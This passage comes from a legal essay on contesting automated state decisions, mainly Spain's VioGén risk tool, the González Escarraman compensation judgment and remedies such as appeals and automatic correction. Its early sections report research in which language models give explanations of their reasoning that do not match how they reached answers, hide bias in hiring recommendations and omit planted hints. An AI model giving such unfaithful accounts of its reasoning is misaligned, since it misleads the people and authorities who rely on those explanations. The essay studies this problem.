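In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the explanation taught in schools, which it had learned separately from its own method of adding.

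In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which is closer to a decision by an authority, the models' written reasoning contained no sign that an applicant's race or sex had affected their recommendations. A rejected applicant who read it would have found no grounds for complaint.

Newer models did better on another test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and constructed an argument for each answer. They found this in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hints only a quarter of the time, so a good result on one test of honest reasoning is weak evidence of how a model will do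 on another.

When an official decides, courts mostly ask whether the stated reasons support the result. A model could meet that standard by writing a letter with good supporting reasons. Such a letter would less easily satisfy the EU court's demand for an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

An authority can test whether a letter gives the real reason for a model's recommendation by changing the file and running the model again. Suppose the model recommends a tag in 16 of 20 runs, and the letter gives two missed appointments as the reason. If the authority deletes the appointments and the model still recommends the tag in 15 of 20 runs, the appointments probably mattered little. A drop to three would support the letter's explanation. The test can mislead if another fact, such as a conviction, would have led to the tag anyway, so the authority should also try removing both.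 It can run these tests only if it has kept the original file, the instructions and the version of the model it used.

### Seeing the data and stopping the measure

The person also needs to check the facts entered into the system. Spain's 2025 instruction requires police to tell a woman the main factors behind her risk level. Molina Sánchez (2026) writes in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* that in practice victims receive only their risk level and a general description of how VioGén works. If so, a woman may never discover that an officer marked "no" for injuries that a doctor had recorded.

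Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* reports that Spain's Supreme Court recognised the right of Civio, a non-profit organisation, to see the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. The ruling, of September 2025, lets experts look for rules that the programmers got wrong. But the code would not help an applicant find out which of her own details counted against her. She needs a much shorter explanation, and Ferrari Zumbini warns that full disclosure can overwhelm people with technical information.

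Winning an appeal is worth little to a man who has worn the tag throughout, so he also needs a court to suspend it in the meantime. The American judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula in a business case, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should step in if

*P* × *H*₁ > (1 − *P*) × *H*₂,

where *P* is the applicant's chance of winning in the end, *H*₁ is the harm to him if the court wrongly refuses to help now, and *H*₂ is the harm to the other side if it wrongly agrees. Suppose that wrongly removing the tag would be three times as bad as wrongly leaving it on. He then needs a better than 75% chance of winning, which he can hardly show without reasons or data. Few judges do this sum, but most weigh the same things, so an authority that delays its explanation can also keep the tag on for longer.

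Suspending a decision does not help a driver whose stop is already over. It also does not help a woman whom the police have refused protection, because suspending the refusal does not protect her. She needs an order for protection or a new risk assessment within days.

### What the officers and the software did in Spain

When the person who needed protection is killed, only the family is left to bring a claim, and they may be able to prove little. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after the VioGén software rated her risk "low". The police accepted the rating and have not released the assessment behind it, according to the New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Without the assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the software rated the risk too low from accurate answers or the officer who filled in the form missed something. The police did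 not interview staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

The score may not have been the only failure. Hemid's husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her despite the restraining order. A breach should lead to a new assessment if the police learn of it, but the report does not establish whether they learned of this one.

The main Spanish judgment on liability concerns the earlier killing of Stefany González Escarraman in October 2016. On 30 September 2020, the National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate her family. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) reproduces much of the judgment and confirms that officers in 2016 could already raise the system's risk level but not lower it. Her level was "no apreciado", the lowest, and the officers did not raise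 it.

The officers had missed or ignored a great deal. The court relied on a dissenting opinion from the Council of State, the government's legal advisory body, which listed

- a medical report of injuries to her face and neck,
- a witness to the attack, the husband's mother,
- her statement that he had once tried to kill his first wife in the Dominican Republic, whose authorities Spanish police could have asked for his record, and
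- an incident at a municipal support office, where he walked in on her interview and staff saw her shaking with fear.

The support office was in contact with the police six days before she died, and they still did not change the level.

Accounts differ on what the software did. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* that the algorithm produced "low" and the officers then recorded "no apreciado". That is hard to reconcile with a system that let officers raise the level but not lower it. The court accepted that the officers had followed the protocol, but according to the dissent there was no trace of the completed forms. Even after a trial, it is therefore unclear what information the software received.

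The family could win anyway because Spanish law does not formally require proof of fault. The state must pay for harm that its services cause if the person had no legal duty to bear it. Most of the Council of State had advised rejecting the claim because they thought the police rating did not cause the death. The court disagreed and awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each of the two children. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) also reports the total of €180,000, which was less than half of what the family had claimed. The court rejected some of the claimed losses and took into account that the police had caused the death only indirectly. It did not rule on the judge who had refused a restraining order, because a claim for judicial error needs a separate procedure.

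#### What a lost chance is worth

Families will often be unable to prove that protection would have worked. Molina Sánchez proposes that the ministry pay them for the lost chance, whether the mistake came from the tool or an officer. The ministry would also have to prove that it acted properly, since it holds the records.

Shifting the burden of proof is sensible, but the proposed calculation seems to pay too little. For a woman who should have been at the high level, Molina Sánchez estimates a 63.8% risk of new violence without protection and 22.4% with it. The ministry would pay the difference, 41.4% of full damages. But out of 1,000 such women, partners would attack 638 without protection and 224 with it, so protection would spare 414 of the 638. A family that brings a claim belongs to that group of 638, so the relevant chance is 414 out of 638, or 65%.

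The figure is 65% at every risk level because Molina Sánchez assumes that going without protection always multiplies the risk by 2.85. That would satisfy an ordinary "more likely than not" test, and the family would receive full damages. But the data are weak. They come from a small sample of unprotected women who may have differed from the protected women, and they cover any new violence, not killings specifically.

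### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly by hand. Ujué Agudo told The New York Times that people treat VioGén similarly: "If the system fails, it's a human error".

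The officers in González Escarraman's case fit this description only partly. They had real control, because they could have questioned the witness and raised the risk level, and the ministry paid the compensation. But the court examined their work in detail and did not examine the formula or its cut-off points. Del Pozo Pérez attributes the ministry's later instructions to police partly to the judgment, but the judgment gave the ministry much less reason to check whether the formula underestimated the risk to other women.

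The ministry runs VioGén, so the family at least knew whom to sue. When a company supplies the software, it can point to its warning that officers must verify the results, as the manufacturer did after Angela Lipps's arrest. The agency can reply that its officers make the decisions, and an officer can say that the agency told them to use the tool.

American law widens these gaps. Officers are immune from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. After *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), people can almost never sue an individual Border Patrol agent for violating the Constitution. A driver can therefore sue the deputy who stopped him, as Schott did, but can rarely recover anything from the analyst who chose his car.

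In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for death, injury or property damage caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. The directive does not cover wrongful detention alone, so it would help someone who was injured more than someone wrongly jailed.

### What each remedy reaches

| Remedy | What it can reach | What it misses |
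|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | A wrong fact or an unsuitable measure in one case | People who do not appeal or never learn of the flag |
| Review of the whole system | Faulty rules, secrecy and discrimination | Harm already done, and mistakes in individual files |
| Automatic correction | Everyone affected by the same identifiable error | Errors that leave no trace in the records |
| Compensation | Losses that nobody can reverse | The next person, unless paying changes the authority's practice |

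Appeals correct few errors if most people do not appeal. If a faulty rule puts tags on 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal and 60% of those win, only 30 people have their tags removed. The authority may treat each case as an exception.

A lawsuit over a whole programme can achieve more. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their criminal histories and repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of those it expected to offend. Deputies also fined families for things like long grass or missing house numbers. The Tampa Bay Times found in 2020 that the programme had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years. Four residents sued, including Robert Jones, whose teenage son was on the list. In a December 2024 settlement, the office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, promised not to revive the programme and paid $105,000.

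The settlement protects everyone in the county from the same programme, but only the four plaintiffs could share the money. Divided among everyone targeted, it would come to about $105 each, which is too little to deter a sheriff elsewhere. Because the parties settled, other courts also have no judgment on the programme to follow.

People who do not know a system flagged them can benefit from a case someone else brings. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it was not transparent enough to check. Campaign groups were among those who brought the case, which did not depend on proof that SyRI had flagged a particular person.

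Automatic correction works best when the authority can identify the error in its own records. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, often with penalties of four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the computer alone had found fraud, and reversed 93% of them. Some of these people had gone bankrupt in the meantime, which refunds could not undo. In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

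Programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron proposed ways to make such errors easier to find. She wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, agencies to publish and test their code, and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer. A record of the rules makes automatic correction possible, because the authority can search for every case in which a faulty rule was applied. This works less well for a language model, which does not apply numbered rules that can be searched for.

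*The Right to Contest AI* (Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, 2021) looks to existing procedures, including credit card billing disputes, for ways to contest AI decisions. An American cardholder may withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates. The same rule would suit automated fines, since the authority would lose little by waiting. It would be dangerous for restraining orders, because a violent man could suspend one just by disputing it.

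Automatic correction could also help people a system has left without protection. After the 2020 judgment, the Spanish police could have searched for every active case where a medical report recorded injuries but the form did not, and sent an officer back to each woman.
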